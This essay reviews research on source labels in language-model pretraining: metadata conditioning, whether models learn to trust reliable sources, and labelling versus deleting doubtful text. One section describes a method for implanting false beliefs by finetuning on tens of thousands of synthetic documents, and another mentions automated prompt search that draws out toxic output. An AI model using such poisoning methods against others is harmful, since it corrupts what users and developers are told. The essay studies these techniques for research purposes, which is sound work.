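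Their program built each string from a single symbol in five steps, each time replacing every symbol with two or three new ones. At each step it chose at random between two sets of replacement rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A label identified the rule sets used in the first step, the first three steps or all five. During training, blanks replaced the label in half of the strings.

The models then completed unlabeled strings. A completion counted as grammatical if some mixture of the rules could have produced the whole string.

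| Tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | One step labelled | Three steps labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Given five tokens, the model trained without labels usually wrote a grammatical string, while the model trained with full labels never did. By 25 tokens the gap had closed, and models trained with partial labels did slightly better. Higuchi and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the rule sets from the models' activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models with three or five steps labelled, but most of these models' disadvantage had disappeared by 50 tokens.

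Without a label, a model has to weight the possible sources by P(s | text so far), the probability of each source s given the text so far. Labels make it easier to learn what each source's text is like, but a model that is often given the label gets less training in estimating those weights.

In the bridge example, formal wording in the question could raise the probability of 1932 from 1/9 to 1/2. A model that can no longer use such cues would stay at 1/9, even if it had learned which date each source gives.

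The score of zero probably exaggerates the damage. Higuchi and colleagues found that, without labels, the models predicted the next token almost equally well, even near the start of a string. There are also few distinct prompts that short, so a few bad completions may account for the whole score. There is a hint of this in the results for one-token prompts, where the model with one step labelled averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Five runs would give those figures if one got everything right and the other four got everything wrong.

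The effect is much milder in models trained on real web pages. The full-address model in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* beat standard training by 1.1 points with five solved examples in the prompt, but by only 0.2 points with none. Fan and colleagues think this confirms the grammar experiments, because the examples give the model more text from which to infer the kind of document.

Fan and colleagues' other runs are stronger evidence for this than that one comparison. The standard model averaged 46.7% with or without examples, and so did the control with empty markers. They also trained seven models with a label or combination of labels, including their MeCo run. Six of the seven scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher with examples than without. Without examples, six of the seven did worse than the standard model, though never by more than 0.9 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern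 suggests that labels slightly lower scores on short prompts.

That drawback matters for trust because people often ask a model a short question with no examples and no label, and on this evidence, training with labels helps least in that situation.

### When the words in the address matter

Random strings worked as well as real names when the test prompts had no label, but the wording of an address can matter when the prompt includes one. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster.com" for OpenBookQA. Adding these addresses before the questions raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and barely changed the standard model's. Because the sites were invented, the model had not been trained on any pages from them and could only use the words in the address.

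Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no solved examples. On four tasks, the MeCo model averaged 54.0% with no address, 57.4% with a trivia website's address and 52.3% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Effect 1 is enough to explain these differences, even if the model makes no judgement about which site is more reliable. Pages on a trivia site probably contain many questions followed by their correct answers, so a model imitating such a page would tend to answer correctly.

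In the news experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, the meaning of a label matters more clearly, because the right answer depends on the country. Their test has 1,700 pairs of prompts covering 17 countries. For a question such as which agency publishes census figures, the model must rank each country's own agency above the other's when the header names that country. Training with labels raised the success rate by only two or three percentage points, to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters and 24.1% for models with 3 billion.

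On this measure, a model that ignored the header would prefer the same answer both times and score zero, but one that chose at random between the two answers in each prompt would score 25%, so the difference between the models is more informative than their individual scores. Even that difference could arise partly because one model reacts more strongly to headers, sometimes in the wrong direction. On a stricter measure, which requires the model to prefer the right answer to all three alternatives in both prompts, the models with labels in training and testing succeeded on only 1.9% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 8.8% at 3 billion.

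The test headers used invented addresses that ended in a country code, such as "/lk" for Sri Lanka. A model trained on random strings couldn't have interpreted a new address like this. But the headers also gave the country's name, so the test can't isolate how much the address contributed. The training addresses did contain useful clues, since 43% of them included a country code somewhere.

Mukherjee and colleagues then put the wrong country's labels on some test questions. The more labels they corrupted, the lower the labelled models scored, while models tested without labels were largely unaffected. When they masked only the country code in the address, accuracy stayed fairly close to normal, which suggests the models also used other parts of the address.

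Classifiers trained on the models' activations could identify an article's country 89.5% of the time for the model trained with addresses and 52.0% of the time for the one trained without. However, the classifiers used the first model's activations from just after it had processed the address, and the second model's from just after it had processed the headline. The result therefore shows only that a model can work out a country from a web address, not that it learned more from the articles.

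Using a label to choose between countries is also easier than judging credibility. Sri Lanka and India each have a census agency, so both answers are true, and the label only indicates which country the question is about. The bridge opened in a single year, so if sources give different years, a model would have to decide which source is right.

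## Whether models learn more from sources that have proved reliable

If the archive has been more reliable than the forum on other subjects, training might make the model learn more readily from whatever the archive publishes next (effect 2). Experiments with small artificial datasets have produced this effect, but a study of a much larger model and more realistic documents found little sign of it.

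### A marker on the text worth memorising

An early experiment with source labels measured how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, giving details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because they had drawn the details at random, they could count the stored knowledge in bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

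Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful data, the biographies they wanted the model to learn, with junk. Useful data made up one-eighth of the tokens. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that any one of them appeared about once or not at all. Each useful fact still came up 100 times, so training took eight times as long. The model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it had without the junk. That rose to half when they put the same special token in front of every useful biography.

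| Exposures to each useful fact | Knowledge stored with junk, no marker | Knowledge stored with junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 300 | 1/3 | about the same |
| 600 | 2/3 | not tested |
| 1,000 | about 3/4 | not tested |

All the fractions are relative to a model trained on each useful fact 100 times with no junk. Without the marker, even ten times as many exposures didn't fully make up for the junk.

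The variety of the junk caused the damage, not its quantity. When the junk described the same 1,000 people over and over, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. This suggests that the marker helps by indicating, before the biography begins, whether a new name will appear again. The name alone doesn't provide that information.

"Useful" in this experiment means repeated often enough to learn, regardless of truth, since the same program invented both sets of people. By this definition, a forum that gives a wrong date for the bridge on a hundred pages would be useful, while an archive full of dates that nobody else mentions would be junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare their token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can find the domains rich in knowledge without help. But they tested a single token that perfectly separated two kinds of text,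 whereas a real corpus has millions of domains, most of which mix the two. The result is a form of effect 2, because the model learned more from the marked text, but it learned to favor text that repeats facts rather than text that gets them right.

### Two news outlets that disagree

Testing whether models learn to prefer accurate sources requires sources that contradict each other and some evidence about which is right. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set up such a test in *Taken out of context* by finetuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, that is, training the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. In that dataset, two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each of 60 invented chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the dataset also included descriptions that named no outlet and agreed with one outlet or the other. For the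 remaining 20, the model had only the conflicting reports.

After finetuning, the researchers asked the model what those 20 chatbots did. Averaged over five runs, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the unlabelled descriptions had always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they had agreed in 90% of cases, and 92% when they had agreed in 75%. When the unlabelled text favoured neither outlet, the model still chose TechNews 60% of the time, perhaps by chance or because GPT-3 already associated a technology outlet with chatbots.

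TechNews's 75% record is the share of disagreements in which it was right, so the share of all its claims that were true could be higher. Suppose an archive is right 95% of the time and a forum 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The archive alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the forum alone in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the archive 83% of the time. A fairly ordinary difference between two sources would therefore fall inside the range where GPT-3 followed the better one almost every time, provided that both sources cover the same subjects and that other text shows which was right.

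The experiment is close to a fair version of the bridge problem, because both outlets reported on every chatbot and differed only in how reliable they had been. But it can't show whether the model learned less from BusinessNews. The unlabelled descriptions worked like a cooldown, and they mostly matched TechNews's reports. The model could have learned both outlets' reports equally well and then used TechNews's whenever a question had no label. Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave as the more reliable outlet said the chatbot would, but the early results were inconclusive.

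### Teaching a model to trust a tag

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated learning about a source from learning its later claims by finetuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

Their data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random alias, so a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". They also wrote definitions that linked aliases to real names. Each definition opened with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias. Each definition and each question was a separate training document, so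 the model never had a definition in its context when answering.

In the first stage, definitions with one tag were always correct. If one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong, so if one said that an alias was Socrates, the answers about that alias did not fit Socrates. The second stage introduced new aliases with definitions but no questions. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had.

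| Stage | People | Tag on the definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Reliable | Yes, and the answers fit the definition |
| 1 | 1,000 | Unreliable | Yes, and the answers contradict the definition |
| 2 | 320 | Reliable | None |
| 2 | 320 | Unreliable | None |
| 2 | 320 | New | None |

Smaller groups of people served as baselines, including some with questions but no definition. When the researchers then asked the model about the second-stage aliases without showing it any tag, it answered more accurately about those that had appeared under the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh tags, fresh aliases and a new division of the people into groups. Because the tags were random strings, the model could not have learned a preference between them in pretraining.

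The second stage gave the model no incentive to treat the tags differently, because it contained no questions that favoring one tag could have helped answer. The model also learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, with practically the same training loss, yet it used one set more when answering questions. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of effect 2 so far. The researchers called it implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model would learn from later documents.

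A more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?", produced lower accuracy overall but a wider gap between the tags. In a separate run, the researchers put the definitions in the prompt with the questions, and the model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one. They treated this result, effect 3, as different and less surprising because the definition was in the prompt.

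### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may reflect larger models' broader factual knowledge more than a better ability to judge sources. A small model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that an answer contradicts the definition, so it can't learn which tag is unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the result with Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and with a second dataset about books and films. They also report it for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, but the evidence for that model is weak. Accuracy fell during training in one version of the experiment, and in another neither the gap nor the ordinary benefit of definitions appeared.

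The effect does not require pretraining on language. The researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on a puzzle in which aliases stood for numbers and questions asked whether an alias's number was in a list. The effect was weak but reliable over 50 runs. When they gave the model more questions about each alias, it answered nearly all of them correctly and the definitions stopped making a difference. In real corpora, a well-known fact similarly appears in so many places that no single source's record could matter much, so Effect 2 would mostly concern obscure facts like the bridge's opening year.

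The gap between the tags depended heavily on batch size, the number of documents the model processes before each parameter update. The main experiments used batches of 256 short documents. The gap shrank as the batches grew, and it effectively disappeared when a batch held almost the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell for every group, so the model may have been learning less of everything. It is hard to say what this result implies for large pretraining runs, because their batches are much bigger than 256 short documents but still a tiny fraction of the corpus.

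The effect also depended on word order. It appeared when definitions ran tag, alias, name, which was the usual order, and when they ran alias, tag, name. When the name came before the alias, the model could barely identify whom an alias stood for, and the tag made no difference on that question. This matches the known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the tag came after both the alias and the name, there was no effect on questions about the name and only a weak one on questions like those in training. This suggests that labels placed after a document may work poorly for teaching a model which sources to trust, though Fan and colleagues found them of some use for other purposes.

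### A 95% record and a tag with no record

In the main experiment, each tag was either always right or always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied the tags' accuracy, making the reliable tag right for a fraction α of people and the unreliable tag right for a fraction 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model's response to a definition depended on whether it fitted the answers, not on its tag. As α rose, the difference in how the model responded to the two tags grew.

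At α = 0.95, when asked whom an alias stood for, the model was more likely to accept a false definition under the reliable tag than a true one under the unreliable tag, even though its training data contained five answers about each of these aliases. If five answers about xyz don't fit Cleopatra, then xyz isn't Cleopatra, however good the tag's record is. In the case of the bridge, a model might repeat an archive's rare mistake even when other pages contain enough information to correct it. Relying on the tag this much also gives people a reason to forge a trusted label.

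These track records are less realistic than those in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, where two outlets contradicted each other about the same chatbots, so one had to be wrong whenever the other was right. The tags introduced different people, yet when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the unreliable tag was wrong for 95% of the people it introduced. Few real websites are wrong that often. A more realistic test would compare a source that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time. Nobody knows whether models would still prefer the more reliable source if the difference were that small.

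The strangest result involves the third tag, which first appeared in the second stage. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases introduced by this tag than on those introduced by the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model did better on aliases introduced by the reliable tag.

The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. A tag with no history would then do well because the model had not learned to discount it. This would not explain why the new tag did better than the reliable one, rather than equally well. But if this explanation is even partly right, a bad reputation would hurt a source much more than a good one would help it. Most web domains contribute only a few pages, so a model would treat most sites the way it treated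 the new tag.

### Two explanations, and what the probes found

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns gradients. The gradient of a document's loss, written ∇L, is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance η the other way. After a step on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

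change in question loss ≈ − η ∇L(question) · ∇L(definition)

Learning the definition also improves the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive. But the model can learn the definition word for word without getting any better at the question if the gradients are at right angles.

The researchers measured this after the first stage, using second-stage definitions the model had not yet seen. On average, a definition's gradient was better aligned with the gradients of its questions when the definition carried the reliable tag. This difference appeared in both the product above and the cosine similarity of the gradients. A third measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed either no difference or the opposite one, probably because the gradients were longer under the reliable tag.

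This locates the effect but doesn't quite explain it. To a first approximation, the product of the gradients measures how much a definition will help, so finding a larger product under the reliable tag is almost the same as finding the effect itself, only earlier in training. It remains unclear why the first stage aligns the gradients. The researchers point to earlier work showing that training in small random batches favours parameters for which the gradients of different examples align, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The batch-size experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because accuracy also fell generally.

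The other hypothesis is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tags, and learn in the first stage that only those stored like definitions with the reliable tag help answer questions. It would store new definitions with that tag the same way, so it would already tend to retrieve them.

To test this, the researchers trained linear classifiers, or probes, to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's activations while it processed a question about that alias. With the standard word order, the probes did no better than chance and couldn't detect whether the alias had been defined at all. They succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. Yet the model preferred the reliable tag under both orders, so it probably doesn't need to recall an alias's tag while answering, although a linear probe could miss information stored in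 a more complicated form. The researchers think a narrower version of the hypothesis is still plausible, in which the model looks only where reliable definitions are and otherwise retrieves noise.

Probes of this kind can also recover information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of aliases, one after another. Probes could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train the probe. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. With some extra finetuning, the model itself could report the training stage of aliases left out of that finetuning with about 80% accuracy. It is less clear that a model also keeps a trace of who said something,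 at least when the source's tag comes first.

A simpler description is that the model had learned what the tags mean, so that one came to work like "is" and the other like "is not". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that the model adopts because it explains the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the comparison to "is" and "is not" helpful but doubt that it would have predicted their result. They also tried the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, using only the second-stage data. The model learned more from the "is" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person lived. Since plain English negation had such an inconsistent effect, there is little reason to expect a random string that has only acquired a similar meaning to do much better.

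### Changing who makes a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, about 20 million tokens in total, together with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually adopted the claim. It used the wrong temperature when writing oven software, and it defended the claim in debates with another model.

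Slocum and colleagues tested whether the apparent source mattered by having Claude, a model from Anthropic, rewrite the finished documents in four ways. One version credited well-known, credible people and institutions, another credited believable but invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation and other sign of authority. None of these three changes noticeably affected how far the model adopted the claims. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday terms, which weakened belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that presents the model with long technical descriptions, so part of it may come from a mismatch in vocabulary. The everyday versions were also more generic, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

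Other features of the documents had larger effects. The researchers began with a poor set of documents that sometimes contradicted the false story, supported it only vaguely, and contained obvious flaws such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude fix one kind of problem at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story or more direct in stating it substantially increased the model's belief in it. Making them look more realistic had a much smaller effect.

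Krestnikov's contradictory mathematics problems provide related evidence on consistency. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was about 5 percentage points above the level expected from copying frequencies. When a learnable rule determined which wrong answer appeared, the share fell to 7 points below that level, though the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong answer selected by the rule. None of these problems had a source. Predictability seems to make false text considerably more probable, whoever its supposed author is.

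### Whether the two results conflict

The newer experiment and the older work on tags measured different things, and they also differed in scale. In a discussion under the forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, one commenter called the work on tags slightly out of date because of the newer experiment. The post's author replied that the amounts of training data differ enormously: perhaps 2 million tokens in the tag experiments, 20 million in the newer study, and 11 billion in some proposals for adding synthetic text to pretraining.

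In the tag experiments, models could learn which source was reliable from the training data. Every definition from a source began with the same short string, and questions about 1,000 people confirmed or contradicted those definitions. Slocum and colleagues gave their sources no such record. A well-known university could have an advantage only if Llama had already learned in pretraining that claims linked to that university tend to be true, and then applied this to new documents that mention it somewhere in the text. This is harder and much closer to what people hope pretraining would achieve.

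The studies also compared different kinds of sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a source that was always right with one that was always wrong. The later study used respected sources, unknown sources or no source, and none had a reputation for being unreliable. If models mainly learn to discount bad sources, as the result with the new tag hints, the later study would have missed the effect. A better test would attribute the cake documents to a notorious hoax site.

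All 40,000 synthetic documents used for finetuning also agreed on the false claims, so the model never had to choose between a university and a hoax site, as it would with the bridge. So much repetition may have pushed belief close to its ceiling, leaving little for a credible source to add. In a separate experiment, belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents. But the ceiling can't explain everything, because switching to everyday language did reduce belief on some tests. A test with a few hundred documents on each side of a dispute would leave more room for the source to affect belief.

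What a model has already learned also affects whether it accepts a new claim. The claim about cakes conflicts with a large number of recipes, whereas a definition of a random alias conflicts with nothing the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to each false claim in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims in how far finetuning succeeded (r² near 0.6). The least plausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained fragile. A model's prior learning about a subject therefore seems to predict whether it will accept a new claim better than the name attached to the claim does.

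In the later study, every synthetic document began with the same short marker, which the researchers added to stop the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. No ordinary web page in the finetuning data carried that marker, so the model could in principle have learned only that the claim holds in marked documents, which is effect 1. But it also asserted the claim in ordinary conversation. A distinctive label evidently isn't enough to keep a claim from spreading to other contexts, at least when nothing else in the new data contradicts it.

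The weaker belief after the switch to everyday language fits a suggestion by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, that truthful writers share recognisable features and that models learn to represent them as a group, or "persona". A model might then judge a source without a name or label. In their experiments, finetuning a model on true answers about some topics made it more truthful about others. With artificial arithmetic data, they found that whether a model forms such a group depends on the structure of its training text. If a technical style marks a text as coming from the truthful group, removing that style could weaken belief more than removing a professor's name, but the mismatch in vocabulary explains the drop equally well.

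Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that training can produce effect 2 when a source has a simple, consistent label and the data repeatedly show whether it was right. There is only weak evidence that ordinary pretraining has already given models a strong version of this effect based on the names of people and institutions.

### No test yet with real web addresses

No published experiment seems to have tested effect 2 by keeping real web addresses in pretraining. The benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used don't compare reliable sites with unreliable ones, and Fan and colleagues did not test which sites' claims their models accepted. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest extending their news experiments to publication dates and types of source, for instance with questions about who is president. A test of credibility needs questions that have one right answer and sources that disagree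 about it, but these questions, like the ones about countries, have several valid answers.

The tag experiments suggest how such a test could work. A developer would pretrain a model with addresses and add invented facts to pages from sites with good and poor records. Each fact would appear equally often and in the same words, with only the address chosen at random. After a cooldown that leaves the invented facts out, the developer would ask about them without giving an address. Higher accuracy on facts from the sites with good records would be effect 2. With 1,000 facts on each side and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be

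√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points, so one training run could reveal a gap of five points or more, though only repeated runs would show how much it varies with the luck of training.

Choosing the sites would probably be harder than running the test. The model can learn a site's record only from how often its claims agree with the rest of the corpus, so an accurate site that contradicts a popular myth could end up with a bad record. The developer would have to measure agreement and accuracy separately, and include some sites that score well on one and badly on the other. Otherwise a positive result could mean only that the model had learned to prefer sites that repeat what most pages say.

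## Labelling doubtful text instead of removing it

Developers usually delete doubtful pages before training. With labels, they can instead keep a page, mark where it came from, and later ask the model for text from a better source. Li and colleagues argue in *KoCo* for keeping such pages, on the grounds that people who read something unreliable remember it together with its source instead of erasing it.

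The two policies lead to different answers for the bridge with nine pages. The table assumes that a model copies the frequencies in its training text.

| Treatment of the nine pages | Probability of 1932, plain question | Probability of 1932, archive's label in front |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all nine without labels | 1/9 | no trained effect |
| Delete all eight forum posts | 1 | no trained effect |
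| Delete seven of the forum posts | 1/2 | no trained effect |
| Delete the archive page by mistake | 0 | no trained effect |
| Keep all nine with labels | 1/9 | 1 |

A good filter works much better than labelling on the plain question. But if the filter deletes the archive page, the correct year is permanently lost, whereas a labelled corpus keeps both dates.

Filters used in practice delete a lot of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the cleaning rules behind DCLM-baseline kept between 28% and 50% of the tokens when applied individually and 13% when applied together, before any quality classifier had run. The paper also trained models on more loosely filtered text and called pretraining "surprisingly resilient".

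It is also hard to know what a filter selects. Many developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), models trained on such pages may predict only some of the good documents well. Filters can also make the same mistake repeatedly. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters meant to remove harmful text and found that they consistently removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

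### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared labelling text with removing it. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information, or follow the style guide for the Python programming language. For each aim, a program scored every sentence or line of code. In conditional training, they put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, and later started the model's output with the "good" marker. For the filtering runs, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

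Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also did well, ranking first or second on all three aims and beating conditional training on Python style.

Filtering reduced general ability more, though, at least by the main measure. Korbak and colleagues estimated how far each model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model, and filtering did worst of all the methods on the personal information and Python tasks. They point out that this measure favours models trained in the ordinary way. On a programming test that counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works, filtering matched standard training, but conditional training did not.

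The paper's introduction lists falsehoods among the things people don't want models to produce, but none of the three aims involves truth. A program can find an insult or a badly indented line from the text alone, but it would need outside evidence to detect that the year given for a bridge is wrong.

### When deletion is the better policy

A model trained on labelled bad text can still produce it. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out bad output. The models trained with labels did far better than standard ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of searching.

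That is a serious drawback if the aim is to keep a model from learning something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The missing capability stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) of finetuning intended to restore it. Keeping the same material under a warning label would have left the knowledge in the model, available to anyone who found a prompt that elicited it.

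Deletion depends on accurate labels too, since something has to decide which text goes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately corrupted the output of a classifier that was right 89% of the time. If a fraction r of its decisions flip, the error rate becomes

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

so flipping one decision in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. Filtering became much less effective as the errors increased, although they found ways to make a usable filter from a poor classifier.

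With a wrong date, by contrast, there is no need to keep the information from a model. A model that has learned that some forum posts wrongly give 1923 can more easily correct someone who has read them. Deleting doubtful claims is therefore justified only if it improves the answers people get.

### The label or the extra text

A model trained on labelled doubtful text may do well because of the labels, or simply because it was trained on more text.

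*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that including doubtful text in training can help. The researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of unlabelled text from 4chan. The 4chan text made the models more toxic at first but also better at recognising toxicity, and the researchers could then push the models' internal activations away from toxicity more effectively. After this adjustment, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained without any. The method also gave a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than two earlier methods that write toxicity labels into the training text.

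Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that removing harmful text from pretraining data could make a model less safe. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them safety training, and then finetuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Harmful requests then succeeded 43.8% of the time against the model pretrained only on the safest text, compared with 38.8% against the model pretrained on unfiltered text. The researchers think the model pretrained on the safest text had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

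Restoring the harmful material in rewritten form, with context and explanations, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals brought it down to 25.1%, and lessons about why the material was harmful brought it to 20.0%. With warning tags scattered through unsafe passages in pretraining as well, it fell to about 8%. A model trained on the tags only in later finetuning had a rate of about 30%, so the timing of the labels seems to matter. During decoding, the researchers used the tags to discard continuations that seemed likely to lead to a warning, rather than asking for a good label as with source labels.

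The largest models in these comparisons come from NVIDIA. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. They turned the overall grade into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label in front of the text. To compare labelling with filtering, they further trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a mathematics corpus, using only documents with the top grade, the top two grades or the top three.

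Including the lower grades gave better results on two mathematics tests, and the gap widened with more computation. The model trained only on the top grade eventually got worse, apparently because it had been trained on the same pages too many times. But all three versions had labels, so the experiment shows the value of keeping more text but little about what the labels added. A lower grade also meant less useful mathematics, which may still have been correct.

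The KoCo experiments include the missing comparison with unlabelled text. Li and colleagues started with the 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues had trained with web addresses, and trained it on 8 billion more tokens from DCLM-baseline. Before this further training, the model averaged 52.42% on ten tests. Training on unlabelled text lowered the average to 51.64%, and training on the half of the pages that a quality classifier rated highest gave 52.36%. Training on unselected text with KoCo's labels raised the average to 53.48%. The test prompts had no labels in any of these cases.

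So labels beat filtering by 1.1 points here, and by 0.7 points in the earlier comparison by Gao and colleagues. Both corpora had already been heavily filtered, which left less for another filter to remove. The results therefore support labelling pages that pass an ordinary filter, but they don't show whether the pages it removed should be brought back.

### Asking for a trivia site

The labelling policy relies on conditional inference to recover the better answer. When Gao and colleagues put the address of either 4chan or a trivia site in front of prompts to their MeCo model, scores changed most on CommonsenseQA. With no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 53.6% with 4chan's address and 60.9% with the trivia site's.

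With 1,000 questions, the drop under 4chan's address could easily be chance. The rise under the trivia site's address is 2.8 standard errors even if the errors in the two scores are independent, so it is probably real.

Much of that rise may come from the model recognising the format. Without a label, five solved examples lifted the same model from 54.7% to 63.8%. The trivia address produced about two-thirds as large a gain, perhaps in the same way. When the prompt already contained five examples, adding an invented quiz site's address raised the score by only 1.4 points.

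Using the invented address "www.factcheckfun.com" as a label raised MeCo's TruthfulQA score from 38.5% to 40.1%. It also raised the score of the standard model, which had never trained with labels, from 35.2% to 37.1%, so metadata conditioning wasn't needed for the improvement. Ordinary web pages mention many addresses, so a standard model can learn what the words in an address suggest.

Gao and colleagues also generated 4,096 passages from each model and used a classifier to score them for toxicity. Starting a passage with Wikipedia's address made both models' output less toxic, with a larger drop for MeCo. MeCo's output with the Wikipedia label was several times less toxic than ordinary generation. This is a useful form of effect 1, predicting text differently given its source, but it isn't evidence about accuracy, since non-toxic text can still contain factual errors.

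A label's effect on format can badly distort a score, as the quality labels from Cui and colleagues show. On one set of programming problems, putting "high" in front of the prompt cut the success rate from 49.6% to 21.8%. With the label, the model gave functions longer, more professional names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" where the test required "find_Volume". It used the wrong name in 58.3% of its answers, compared with 3.9% without the label, and almost all the misnamed answers failed automatically.

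When the prompt included the function's name, the label "high" raised the score from 52.1% to 59.4%, but "low" raised it to 61.5%. On this test, having a label helped, but a better grade didn't help more. If a change of format can lower a score by 28 points without any loss of skill, it can presumably also raise one by a few points without any gain in knowledge.

### Amplifying a label

A label's effect may be too weak to change an answer. Fan and colleagues strengthened it with a method borrowed from image generation, called classifier-free guidance. The model processes the prompt twice, once with the label and once without. For each possible next token it produces two scores, known as logits, which a standard function later converts into probabilities. The guided score is

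guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 0 ignores the label, setting it to 1 gives ordinary conditional inference, and values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect.

Suppose a labelled model gives 1932 a probability of 1/9 on the plain question and 60% with the archive's address in front. If 1923 is the only alternative, the odds on 1932 are 0.125 and 1.5, so the label multiplies them by 12. Guidance raises that multiplier to the power γ:

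guided odds = 0.125 × 12^γ

At γ = 1.5 the odds are 5.2, a probability of 84%, and at γ = 2 the probability is 95%. Raising γ adds no evidence about the bridge, so if the archive's label had moved the model towards a wrong year, guidance would have made it more confident in that year.

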